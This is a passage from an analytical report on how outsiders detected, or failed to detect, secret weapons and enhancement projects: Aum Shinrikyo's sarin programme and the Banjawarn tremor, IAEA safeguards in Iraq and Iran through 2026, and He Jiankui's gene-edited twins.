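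The law on religious corporations made police more cautious. The post-war government introduced it in 1947, under strong American influence, to prevent a return to the imperial government's persecution of religious groups. It barred authorities from investigating a recognised group's "religious activities or doctrine", and officials read this broadly enough to cover most of the group's businesses. Police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese officials and specialists told the Senate staff that the law and the government's reluctance made this difficult or impossible in practice. About 200,000 groups had this protection, and the great majority were law-abiding.

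Aum also had members inside the institutions that might have stopped it, including soldiers and at least two serving police officers. In March 1995, Tokyo police finally planned a raid to look for a notary public whom the group had kidnapped. Soldiers who belonged to Aum warned its leaders, according to documents that the Senate staff reviewed, and the leaders ordered the subway attack to disrupt the investigation.

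Foreign governments also had clues. Aum had run an office in New York since 1987 and had bought radio time in Russia. Yet a senior American law enforcement official told the Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen". Export controls were part of the problem, because they restricted sales to particular countries. Japan was an ally, so Aum's buyers from there could buy design software that American companies could not freely sell to China.

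Suppliers sometimes noticed more than governments did, and AI companies may do the same with criminal customers today. Zygo reported its doubts in 1993. According to the Senate staff, employees of Hobart Laser Products, a California company, tried and failed in March 1995 to learn why Aum urgently wanted a laser welder costing about $450,000. Neither company had any way to know about Matsumoto or the soil samples. The machines also had ordinary industrial uses, so the most the companies could reasonably do was refuse a sale and tell the authorities.

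Australia reacted more firmly than most countries. After the customs search, its federal police passed information to the immigration department, which refused visas to the group's leader Asahara and 16 others in October 1993. Two other members still obtained visas and stayed on the group's property until April 1994.

### The tremor near the Australian property

The property was Banjawarn, a remote 500,000-acre sheep station in Western Australia. Aum bought it through a front company in June 1993 and sold it at a loss in July 1994, shortly after the Matsumoto attack. After the Tokyo attack in March 1995, the new owners invited police in. Tests found a breakdown product of sarin in the soil and in the wool of dead sheep. The Senate staff put the number of dead sheep at about 29 in one place and 24 in another, and conclude that Aum had tested sarin on the station. The residue was in the open,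 but nobody had a reason to look for it before the Tokyo attack.

On the night of 28 May 1993, an earthquake-like tremor of magnitude 3.6 shook the area around Banjawarn, and witnesses described a streak of light across the sky. After the Tokyo attack, a local geologist, Harry Mason, suggested to the authorities that Aum had tested a nuclear bomb or an exotic electromagnetic weapon. The group had sought nuclear technology in Russia, and Banjawarn lay in an area with a known uranium deposit. VICE's *Did a Japanese Cult Detonate a Nuclear Bomb in the Australian Desert?* describes how Senator Sam Nunn pressed for the Senate inquiry to examine the event. The inquiry consulted the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), a research consortium whose global network had recorded the tremor.

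The first step is to ask how large an explosion would produce that magnitude. Chyba, van der Vink and Hennet (1998), in *Monitoring the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, use this formula for underground explosions in regions where the rock carries seismic waves well, as it does in Western Australia:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons of high explosive. A magnitude of 3.6 corresponds to a yield of about 0.07 kilotons, or 70 tons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 200 times as powerful. The formula comes from explosions of 2 to 200 kilotons, so this estimate is an extrapolation. A failed nuclear device could also be that weak, and a large cavity can muffle a stronger explosion, so the magnitude alone could not rule out a nuclear explosion.

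The shape of the waves was more informative. Dunning's *The Banjawarn Bang* (2016) explains that records of nuclear tests begin with a sharp jolt and then fade, whereas the Australian record was smoother and looked much more like that of a natural earthquake. The seismologists ruled out a nuclear explosion, according to *Seismic Mystery Remains in Australia* (1997), a press release from the US National Science Foundation.

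The dates also count against the theory. Dunning notes that Aum paid for the property on 1 June, three days after the tremor, and moved no people or equipment there until September. Its representatives had toured properties in the area in April, so they knew the place, but a visit of a few days was far too short to set up a nuclear test site.

Seismologists had more trouble working out what had happened. An iron meteorite could explain both the tremor and the light. An impact converts only about a fiftieth as much of its energy into seismic waves as an underground nuclear explosion does, so the meteorite would have had to strike with the energy of about 3.7 kilotons of TNT. Chyba and colleagues estimate that this would leave a crater about 125 metres wide, and that such an impact happens on land about once in 30 years. Preliminary searches found no crater, but this is weak evidence against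 an impact, because at the time even a magnitude 4 event might only be located to within an area of about 10,000 square kilometres.

Judging by base rates, an earthquake is the more likely explanation. A formula that Chyba and colleagues cite implies about 17,000 earthquakes of at least this magnitude worldwide each year, or about half a million for every comparable meteorite impact on land. Western Australia has fewer earthquakes than many regions, but even there they are more common than such impacts. The main reason to consider a meteorite is the streak of light that witnesses reported, and Mason collected many of the stranger reports almost two years later. Dunning favours a meteor that exploded in the air, as one did over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, but accepts that an ordinary earthquake and a fireball may have coincided.

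Open data ruled out the most frightening explanation without identifying the right one. The seismic recordings were still in an archive when someone thought to ask about them, and scientists outside government could analyse them and publish their reasoning. But seismometers could not have detected the sarin tests, which were the real weapons work at Banjawarn.

### Could outsiders have stopped it?

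Unlike some small groups, Aum was well known before it acted. It put up 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, sold books, broadcast on the radio and quarrelled publicly with its neighbours, and its leaders were famous. The weapons programme was much less visible, since most members appear to have known nothing about it.

Before Matsumoto, though, it was hard to tell that the group was making nerve gas. Complaints about smells are common and usually have some other cause. In September 1994 unknown fumes gave 231 people in seven towns in western Japan rashes and sore eyes. In April 1995 a gas at Yokohama station sent more than 500 people to hospital, and police arrested a man outside the group. If a screening test had flagged just 1 percent of Japan's recognised religious groups, police would have had 2,000 to examine. Readers of the table above already know which complaints mattered.

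That excuse is much weaker after July 1994. By then, somebody had killed people with a nerve agent, the victims lived beside judges hearing a case against Aum, and Aum had just turned police away from a compound that gave off strange fumes. By late 1994 there was also residue in the soil, and these clues came from largely separate sources. The authorities failed to act even though the group was visible for the last eight months before the Tokyo attack.

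They could also have stopped it without detecting any weapons. Sakamoto and his family disappeared in 1989, at least three years before the chemical research began, according to the Senate staff. A successful murder investigation would probably have sent several of the programme's future leaders to prison.

Even weak policing hindered Aum's weapons programme. According to Global Security Newswire, the 2011 study calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" but finds that occasional police action made the group shelve its weapons work several times. Because of the smell complaint of July 1994, Aum lost its only tested means of spreading sarin on a large scale, and the batch it used in Tokyo was poor. Chemical weapons specialists told the Senate staff that a better batch and a better method could have killed tens of thousands.

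But partial action also warned the group. It had time to destroy evidence after the Yomiuri report, and it attacked the subway because it knew a raid was coming. A fast, secret search in January would have been safer than leaving the group alone or letting it learn that police were interested. When police finally raided the group, 2,500 officers searched sites across Japan within days and found ingredients for 6.5 tons of sarin, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

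The attack changed what people expected from other groups. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed in that time. Olson's forecast about the subway was right, but officials who acted on every such forecast would have spent most of their time on false alarms. His deserved more attention because sarin had already killed people in Matsumoto and the killers were still free.

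## Nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran: one missed, one imagined, one exposed

Iraq's nuclear scientists worked under closer watch than the Soviet biologists or Aum's chemists. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited the country's main nuclear research centre about twice a year and found its declared material in order, while scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in neighbouring buildings. War ended that work in 1991. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because US intelligence agencies wrongly believed the work had restarted. Outsiders did better with Iran, where they exposed two enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, before either had enriched any uranium.

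### What a clean inspection meant

Before 1991 the IAEA worked much like an auditor. Under its standard contract, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state reports every site that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste stores, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors count the containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material in storage. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

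Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share to around 90 percent for a typical bomb. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) shows how an auditor would check an enrichment plant. For every 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium that go in, 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium come out. Of the 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in the original material, 3.6 should be in the enriched uranium and 3.5 in the depleted uranium. If inspectors found only 3 kilograms in the depleted uranium, they would ask where the other half kilogram had gone.

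This arithmetic covers only declared plants. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. On these figures, producing that much takes about seven tonnes of natural uranium. If a state mined seven tonnes itself and enriched them in an undeclared plant, its declared accounts would still balance.

Negotiators knew about this gap when they wrote the standard agreement in the early 1970s. Baker reports that specialists think the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and doubted that most countries could build a complete chain of nuclear plants on their own. Many governments would also have refused to let foreign inspectors go wherever they liked.

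### The machines nobody was looking for

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981, Iraqi scientists looked for a way to enrich uranium in secret, even though Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. They tried several methods and put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnet bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors.

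American engineers had built such machines, called calutrons, during the Second World War and used them to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Calutrons use enormous amounts of electricity, and the United States switched to other methods soon after the war. It later declassified much of the technical literature, apparently because few people expected anyone to want it, and Iraqi scientists read it. Export controls in the 1980s focused on newer methods, so orders for large magnets and power supplies attracted less attention than orders for centrifuge parts would have.

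Iraq did the research at Tuwaitha, the centre that the IAEA was inspecting, and built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Tarmiya had a heavy power supply and large buildings that satellites could photograph, but analysts did not recognise it as an enrichment plant because they were looking for other kinds of plant. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) records that American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites.

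After the war the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and gave inspectors far wider powers than they had under safeguards. Iraq at first denied any secret enrichment work, and an inspection in May 1991 did not establish what Tarmiya was for. Around that time an Iraqi engineer reached American forces and described the calutron programme. Satellite images then showed trucks moving large round objects between military sites. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy near Fallujah and photographed the calutron parts it was carrying while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in early July.

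Outsiders took about nine years to detect the programme, and would probably have taken longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. The engineer told them what kind of machine to look for, which allowed them to make sense of the satellite images. The inspectors' photographs gave the Security Council evidence it could see for itself. None of this information came from the routine inspections. But the calutrons had produced only a small fraction of the uranium a bomb needs, so there was still time to act.

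Inspectors learned of a more alarming plan four years later. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it handed inspectors a large store of documents. These described a crash programme, begun in August 1990, to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and make a single bomb. Inspectors had checked the fuel in November 1990 and found it all in place. The bombing stopped the project before Iraq could carry it out.

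*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between proliferation strategies, which fits this change of plan. Some states hide a programme until they have a weapon, some sprint openly for one, and others hedge, building up the means under cover of civilian work while putting off the decision to build a weapon. Iraq had been hiding for years and then tried to sprint. Inspections every six months give little protection against a sprint, even at a site whose accounts are always correct.

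### New powers for inspectors

The discovery of Iraq's programme changed what governments would let the IAEA look for. The agency began to use powers it had not used before, such as environmental sampling, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, although the state may say it cannot provide access and offer a nearby location instead.

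Environmental sampling works because enrichment plants leak microscopic particles, which settle on walls, floors and clothes. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the share of uranium-235 in individual particles. Natural uranium has almost the same share everywhere, so a particle with a clearly different share must have come from an industrial process. This is much stronger evidence than a suspicious building or purchase. Sampling could have exposed Iraq's calutrons at Tuwaitha, since inspectors were already visiting the site.

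But someone has to choose the right building and get inside. The National Academies note that radiation from even unshielded nuclear material is detectable only within about 100 metres. According to Baker, the protocol helps mainly by letting inspectors follow up governments' tips about suspect places.

More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted the protocol. The IAEA does not claim to know whether the others have secret plants. Even where the protocol applies, the agency can take years to reach a conclusion. At the end of 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

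### The programme that did not exist

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its scientists. Its 2004 final report concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, although he hoped to do so once sanctions ended.

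President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman to find out what had gone wrong. In March 2005 the commission reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes abroad. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The US Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists thought the dimensions were wrong for centrifuges and noticed that they matched those of the tubes in an Iraqi artillery rocket. The CIA replied that Iraq had asked for greater precision than a rocket needed. The Survey Group later found that rockets were the best explanation. The commission faulted army rocket specialists who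 had supported the CIA without knowing enough about comparable rockets.

The error about biological weapons came largely from one man. An Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories that made germ weapons. American agencies circulated about a hundred reports based on his account, which could not corroborate one another because they all relied on him. The agencies never questioned him directly before the war, because German intelligence controlled access to him. The commission found that he had supplied almost everything they believed about the laboratories, and that he had made it up.

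Satellite images also misled analysts, who saw what looked like growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002. The commission pointed out that satellites had also started photographing those sites more often. Closer monitoring should be expected to reveal more activity at a site even if nothing there has changed.

The 1991 discovery helps explain why so many analysts read these clues the same way. They had badly underestimated Iraq once, and the commission found that they were determined not to do so again. Suppose a country with a secret nuclear programme is twice as likely to order such tubes as a country without one. An analyst who starts with a 10 percent suspicion should raise it to 18 percent after hearing of the order, and one who starts at 80 percent should raise it to 89. Both have reasoned correctly, and nearly all of their disagreement comes from what they believed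 beforehand.

Analysts had good reason to start out highly suspicious of Saddam Hussein's government, which had hidden a large programme, lied to inspectors and surrendered important documents only after Kamel fled. Their serious mistake came afterwards, when they attributed the lack of evidence to skilful Iraqi concealment. If finding a clue makes a programme more likely, a competent search that finds nothing must make it less likely. An analyst who becomes more suspicious in both cases cannot learn anything from the search. Kamel had also told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but analysts gave more weight to his revelations about past deception.

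Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and their findings were largely correct. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. He also said that letters describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. IAEA staff had reportedly discovered this within hours, partly by checking the names of officials on the internet.

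The inspectors' failure before 1991 was weak evidence about what they would miss later, though American officials who doubted them could point to it. The earlier inspectors checked declared material at agreed places, while the later ones could enter almost any building in Iraq.

Iraq had also made its innocence hard to prove. It had secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons in 1991 without keeping records that could satisfy inspectors, and the Survey Group thought Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had some. South Africa, by contrast, gave the IAEA a full history of its programme and a list of the people involved after it dismantled its six nuclear weapons, and let inspectors go to any relevant place. The National Academies describe how the inspectors used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day. The result matched the declared stock to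 within 25 kilograms, about 5 percent. Even with full cooperation, the margin of error was large enough to hide what the IAEA would count as roughly one bomb's worth.

### Natanz and Fordow

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites. One was near Natanz, in central Iran. The group described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel, but it was being built to enrich uranium, a process that can produce material for weapons as well as reactor fuel.

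The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research organisation in Washington, then bought commercial satellite images of the area. Its analysts David Albright and Corey Hinderstein saw very large halls under construction below ground level, which an ordinary fuel factory would not need. In December they published the images and concluded that Natanz was probably a centrifuge enrichment plant. ElBaradei visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, beside underground halls with room for about 50,000.

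People still disagree about who discovered Natanz. The opposition group credits its own sources inside Iran. Several journalists and arms control specialists have reported that American intelligence was already watching the site, and some suspect that Israel or another government passed the information to the exiles. The agencies have not published the files that could settle the question. If the sceptics are right, the press conference shortened the detection lag for the public but not for governments. Either way, the satellite images were valuable because people who distrusted both the exiles and the spy agencies could examine them.

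The lag also depends on what counts as the start. Natanz had been under construction for perhaps two years, but Iran later told the IAEA that its centrifuge work dated from 1985. Iran spent most of those seventeen years on research and on purchases from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. These activities leave much smaller traces than an excavation.

Building the plant did not clearly break Iran's safeguards agreement, because the rules Iran then followed required it to report a new facility only six months before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors found the violation at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran delayed their access and renovated the building, but samples they took in August 2003 still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

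Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested work on a bomb. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and comparisons with equipment from Pakistan supported this explanation for most of them. The sampling had revealed a real violation, but it had also nearly caused a false alarm about bomb work.

At Fordow, governments were ahead of independent analysts. On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA by letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American officials said they had followed the project for several years and thought Iran had disclosed the plant only because it had learned that they knew. Independent analysts found the tunnel entrances on commercial images within days of the announcement. They could probably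 have photographed the entrances much earlier, but Iran has many tunnels and they did not know which hillside to examine.

Fordow's size was the best evidence of its purpose. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 of them a year. Fordow had space for about 3,000 centrifuges, each of which could produce perhaps one unit a year. The plant would have needed more than thirty years to make one year's fuel for such a reactor. One bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,000 units, which Fordow could have supplied in less than two years.

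Iran said it needed a protected reserve in case someone bombed Natanz. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, still says Iran built underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The attacks of 2025 make that fear look reasonable, so the underground location is weaker evidence of a weapons plan than it seemed in 2009. But the threat of attack doesn't explain why a civilian reserve should be so small.

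### How good is the record?

Baker's 2023 review found no known major failures in the strongest system of each type, but several in the safeguards that preceded the Additional Protocol.

| Verification system | Known cases that tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards alone | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; secret research in Yugoslavia and purchases in South Korea | The IAEA failed to notice them |
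| Comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Iran's undeclared work with nuclear material | The IAEA detected the work, after an unknown delay, but not its details |
| Inspections under three American treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia | One alleged case, a banned Russian missile | The United States detected it and accused Russia in 2014 |
| The global network that listens for nuclear tests | Six North Korean tests | The network detected all six |

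The older system had some successes. Early inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had reported. In Syria, the IAEA eventually concluded that a building Israel bombed in 2007 had very likely been a secret reactor. One clue was a shipment of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Reporting duties can help even when a state lies, because its account has to match other parties' records.

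The stronger systems have a good record, but over very few attempts. If a system had a 61 percent chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, it would still detect six out of six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Six successes out of six are fairly good evidence that a system misses fewer than four attempts in ten, but they can't show that it misses fewer than one in ten. A single success, such as the Additional Protocol's in Iran, is compatible with almost any detection rate.

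The six North Korean tests were also easy to detect, since the government announced them. The table leaves out any attempt that nobody discovered.

Baker acknowledges most of this and calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. He doubts that many successful secret programmes remain undiscovered, because a state that builds a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, although Israel and South Africa were slow to say so, and because new governments often reveal what their predecessors did. The shortage of attempts could also mean that the protocol deters cheating, but it is hard to tell, because the protocol is voluntary and states with something to hide have a reason to refuse it.

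Baker's conclusion that the newer safeguards are better than the old ones still seems right. They fix the weakness that Iraq exploited, and inspectors using them found human-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran. But the absence of known failures is not a measured success rate. Inspectors also don't deserve credit for every programme that failed to produce a bomb, since war stopped Iraq's and an air raid stopped Syria's reactor.

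### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. According to a text of the agency's November 2026 report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June.

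Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November. A wider war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA expected inspections to restart after an American-Iranian memorandum, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites.

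By late 2026 the IAEA could check very little in Iran. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station. Iran does not currently apply the Additional Protocol, and the UK Government complains in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that it also ignores the rule requiring early notice of new plants. In September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026).

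The main worry is Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but that inspectors have been unable to verify the stock since the June 2025 attacks. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half times the 25 kilograms from which the IAEA considers that a bomb might be made.

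Another gap is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on the day of the board's finding, and the bombing began before inspectors could visit. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stores uranium enriched to 60 percent. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels but not what they carry.

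Satellites are more useful for watching the damaged plants. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper. This is reassuring about a return to large-scale enrichment, but much less so about the existing stock. The strikes destroyed much of what outsiders could see from space, and outsiders now have to look for containers that fit in a truck. The National Academies estimated that a building the size of a house could hold enough material for hundreds of weapons, and that satellites would probably not find such a store. Allison and Herzog add that a state can do the final work on a bomb in small laboratories.

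The IAEA has reported that it cannot verify what happened to the material. It has not found that Iran diverted it, and none of this is evidence that Iran is making a bomb. Iraq in 2003 showed why missing information should not be treated as proof of concealment. Iran's past secrecy is a good reason to press for access, but a government that has been attacked twice also has an innocent reason to hide its most valuable material.

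Iran argues that inspections during a war would help its enemies choose targets, and has accused Grossi of passing information to the United States and Israel. The suspicion has some precedent, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. On 29 November 2026 Eslami repeated that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them.

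The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. The National Academies considered insiders the surest way to find a hidden store, and an Iraqi engineer did more to expose the calutrons than years of inspections had. But a reward that large could also attract another fabricator like Curveball, and without inspectors on the ground it would be much harder to tell fabricators from genuine informants.

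## Secret human enhancement: gene-edited children and organised doping

Human enhancement means using medicine to give healthy people an advantage. A secret enhancement project leaves little for satellites or customs officers to find. Iran had to dig into a mountain to build Fordow, but the first known attempt to make gene-edited children took a team of about ten and some cooperative fertility clinics. Most of the evidence against the projects described here came from people close to them, or from records that the projects' sponsors had reason to create.

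### The edited twins

He Jiankui (surname He) is a Chinese biophysicist who trained at Rice and Stanford and then taught at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He planned to use CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called CCR5 in human embryos. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, enters cells through the protein this gene produces.

The fathers in his trial had HIV but the mothers did not, and a routine laboratory procedure already kept the virus away from the embryos. The edit was supposed to protect healthy children from infection later in life. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) placed this between treatment and enhancement, and compared it to a vaccine. Unlike a vaccine, an edit to an embryo can pass to later generations, which is one reason the United States and much of Europe do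 not allow edited embryos to be used to start a pregnancy.

*The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that in January 2017 He Jiankui told a small meeting in California about editing CCR5 in mice, monkeys and human embryos that could not develop. He said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he asked a hospital ethics committee in Shenzhen to approve creating gene-edited people, with those problems still unsolved.

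The approval had seven signatures. The hospital, HarMoniCare, later said that the committee had never met about the project and that the signatures were probably forged. But Marchione reports in *First gene-edited babies* that the committee's head had defended the work to a reporter, saying "We think this is ethical", so the hospital's denial does not settle whether the approval was genuine.

The first two couples went through the consent forms on 10 June 2017. An early attempt at pregnancy failed, and He Jiankui learned in April 2018 that a later one had succeeded. By his account, the team had edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 of them in six attempts. The mother gave birth to twin girls in October or early November 2018 (accounts differ).

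On 8 November He Jiankui posted a description of the trial in China's public clinical trial registry. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found it and published his story on 25 November, two days before an international summit on gene editing opened in Hong Kong. The Associated Press published its own interviews within hours, and He Jiankui released videos announcing the births. Outsiders had detected the trial about twenty months after the ethics application, too late to protect the twins.

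### The scientists who already knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening, including these scientists.

| Scientist | What he knew beforehand | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford, a former adviser | The plan, some years ahead; the pregnancy in April 2018 | Says he discouraged it, then urged proper ethical review. Congratulated He Jiankui on the pregnancy |
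| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company | The plan early on; the pregnancy in April 2018 | Warned of the risk to his career, and privately hoped the experiment would fail |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, a Nobel laureate | The pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected by email, asked not to hear more, and remained an adviser to the company until December |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | The ethics approval, in early 2018 | Told him angrily that the plan was wrong, and assumed he would stop |
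| William Hurlbut, Stanford | The plan, from long conversations; suspected a pregnancy by autumn 2018 | Tried repeatedly to dissuade him |
| Rudolf Jaenisch, MIT | The plan, before any pregnancy | Called it "nuts" and heard no more |
| Mark DeWitt, Berkeley | The draft paper | Says he tried to dissuade him and gave only general comments |
| Michael Deem, Rice, his doctoral adviser | The project itself; watched a consent meeting | Defended the work. His lawyers later denied that he had met the parents |
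| Yu Jun, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sat in on the first consent meeting | Says he paid little attention and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos |
| Pei Duanqing, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The implanted embryos, a few months before the summit, according to He Jiankui | Reportedly criticised the work strongly. Declined to discuss it |

Most of these details come from Cohen and the Associated Press's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Stanford reviewed the conduct of its three scientists and cleared them, without publishing the details.

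Several of these scientists knew nearly the whole story, whereas each police force in Japan had held only a fragment of the evidence against Aum. Some kept quiet because they thought they had talked him out of it, or doubted that he would go through with it. Others felt bound by confidentiality, which scientists rely on when they share unpublished work. Porteus said that he had thought about telling someone but did not know whom to tell. Greely (2019) adds in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* that an informer risks a lawsuit and the contempt of colleagues.

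Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, replies that anyone worried enough could have written a blog post or gone to a dean, a scientific society or the US National Institutes of Health. This seems right about the scientists who knew of a pregnancy in April 2018. A warning then would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception, but it might have prevented the second pregnancy with an edited embryo that He Jiankui disclosed in Hong Kong. Porteus had a better excuse in early 2018, because he knew only of a stated intention and a claim of ethical approval.

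Confidentiality also kept the project secret in the last few weeks before the announcement. Editors at *Nature* had the manuscript, and the Associated Press had shown it to three American experts for comment. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Recent Human Germline Editing News* counts at least eight American scientists who knew about the project well in advance, and none of them leaked it.

Greely wants scientists to have a duty to report dangerous or unethical research. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes an international channel for reporting experiments like this one. Greely concedes that such an office would have to sift through many complaints from rivals and disgruntled colleagues. But a complaint that includes an email announcing a pregnancy would be easy to prioritise.

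How much Chinese officials knew is still unclear. State media reported that He Jiankui had evaded supervision and defied government bans, and his university said it had known nothing. Cohen obtained a text message in which He Jiankui said he had discussed the date of the announcement with a "mayor". Two of his associates identified this person as a district official. If they are right, at least one local official knew before the public did, but that is weak evidence that the national government approved.

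### What the registry could show

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe an experiment on people, ideally before they recruit anyone. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial that goes badly. He Jiankui registered his trial late, apparently only because *Nature* requires authors to register a trial before submitting a paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

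The documents named the gene, the hospital and the university, and described a plan to transfer edited embryos to the womb. They also included results of genetic tests on fetuses as old as 24 weeks, and one fetus appeared to have a mix of differently edited cells. Regalado could report that the attempt was well advanced, but not whether any child had been born. Within days, others found a second late registry entry by He Jiankui, for editing a different gene, PCSK9, in embryos (BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos*).

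The registry's staff had noticed problems too, and on 8 November they told He Jiankui that his trial did not meet their requirements and asked about its ethics review, consent process and funding. He had not answered by 28 November, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. The entry was public in the meantime, so a journalist could read it before the staff had resolved these problems.

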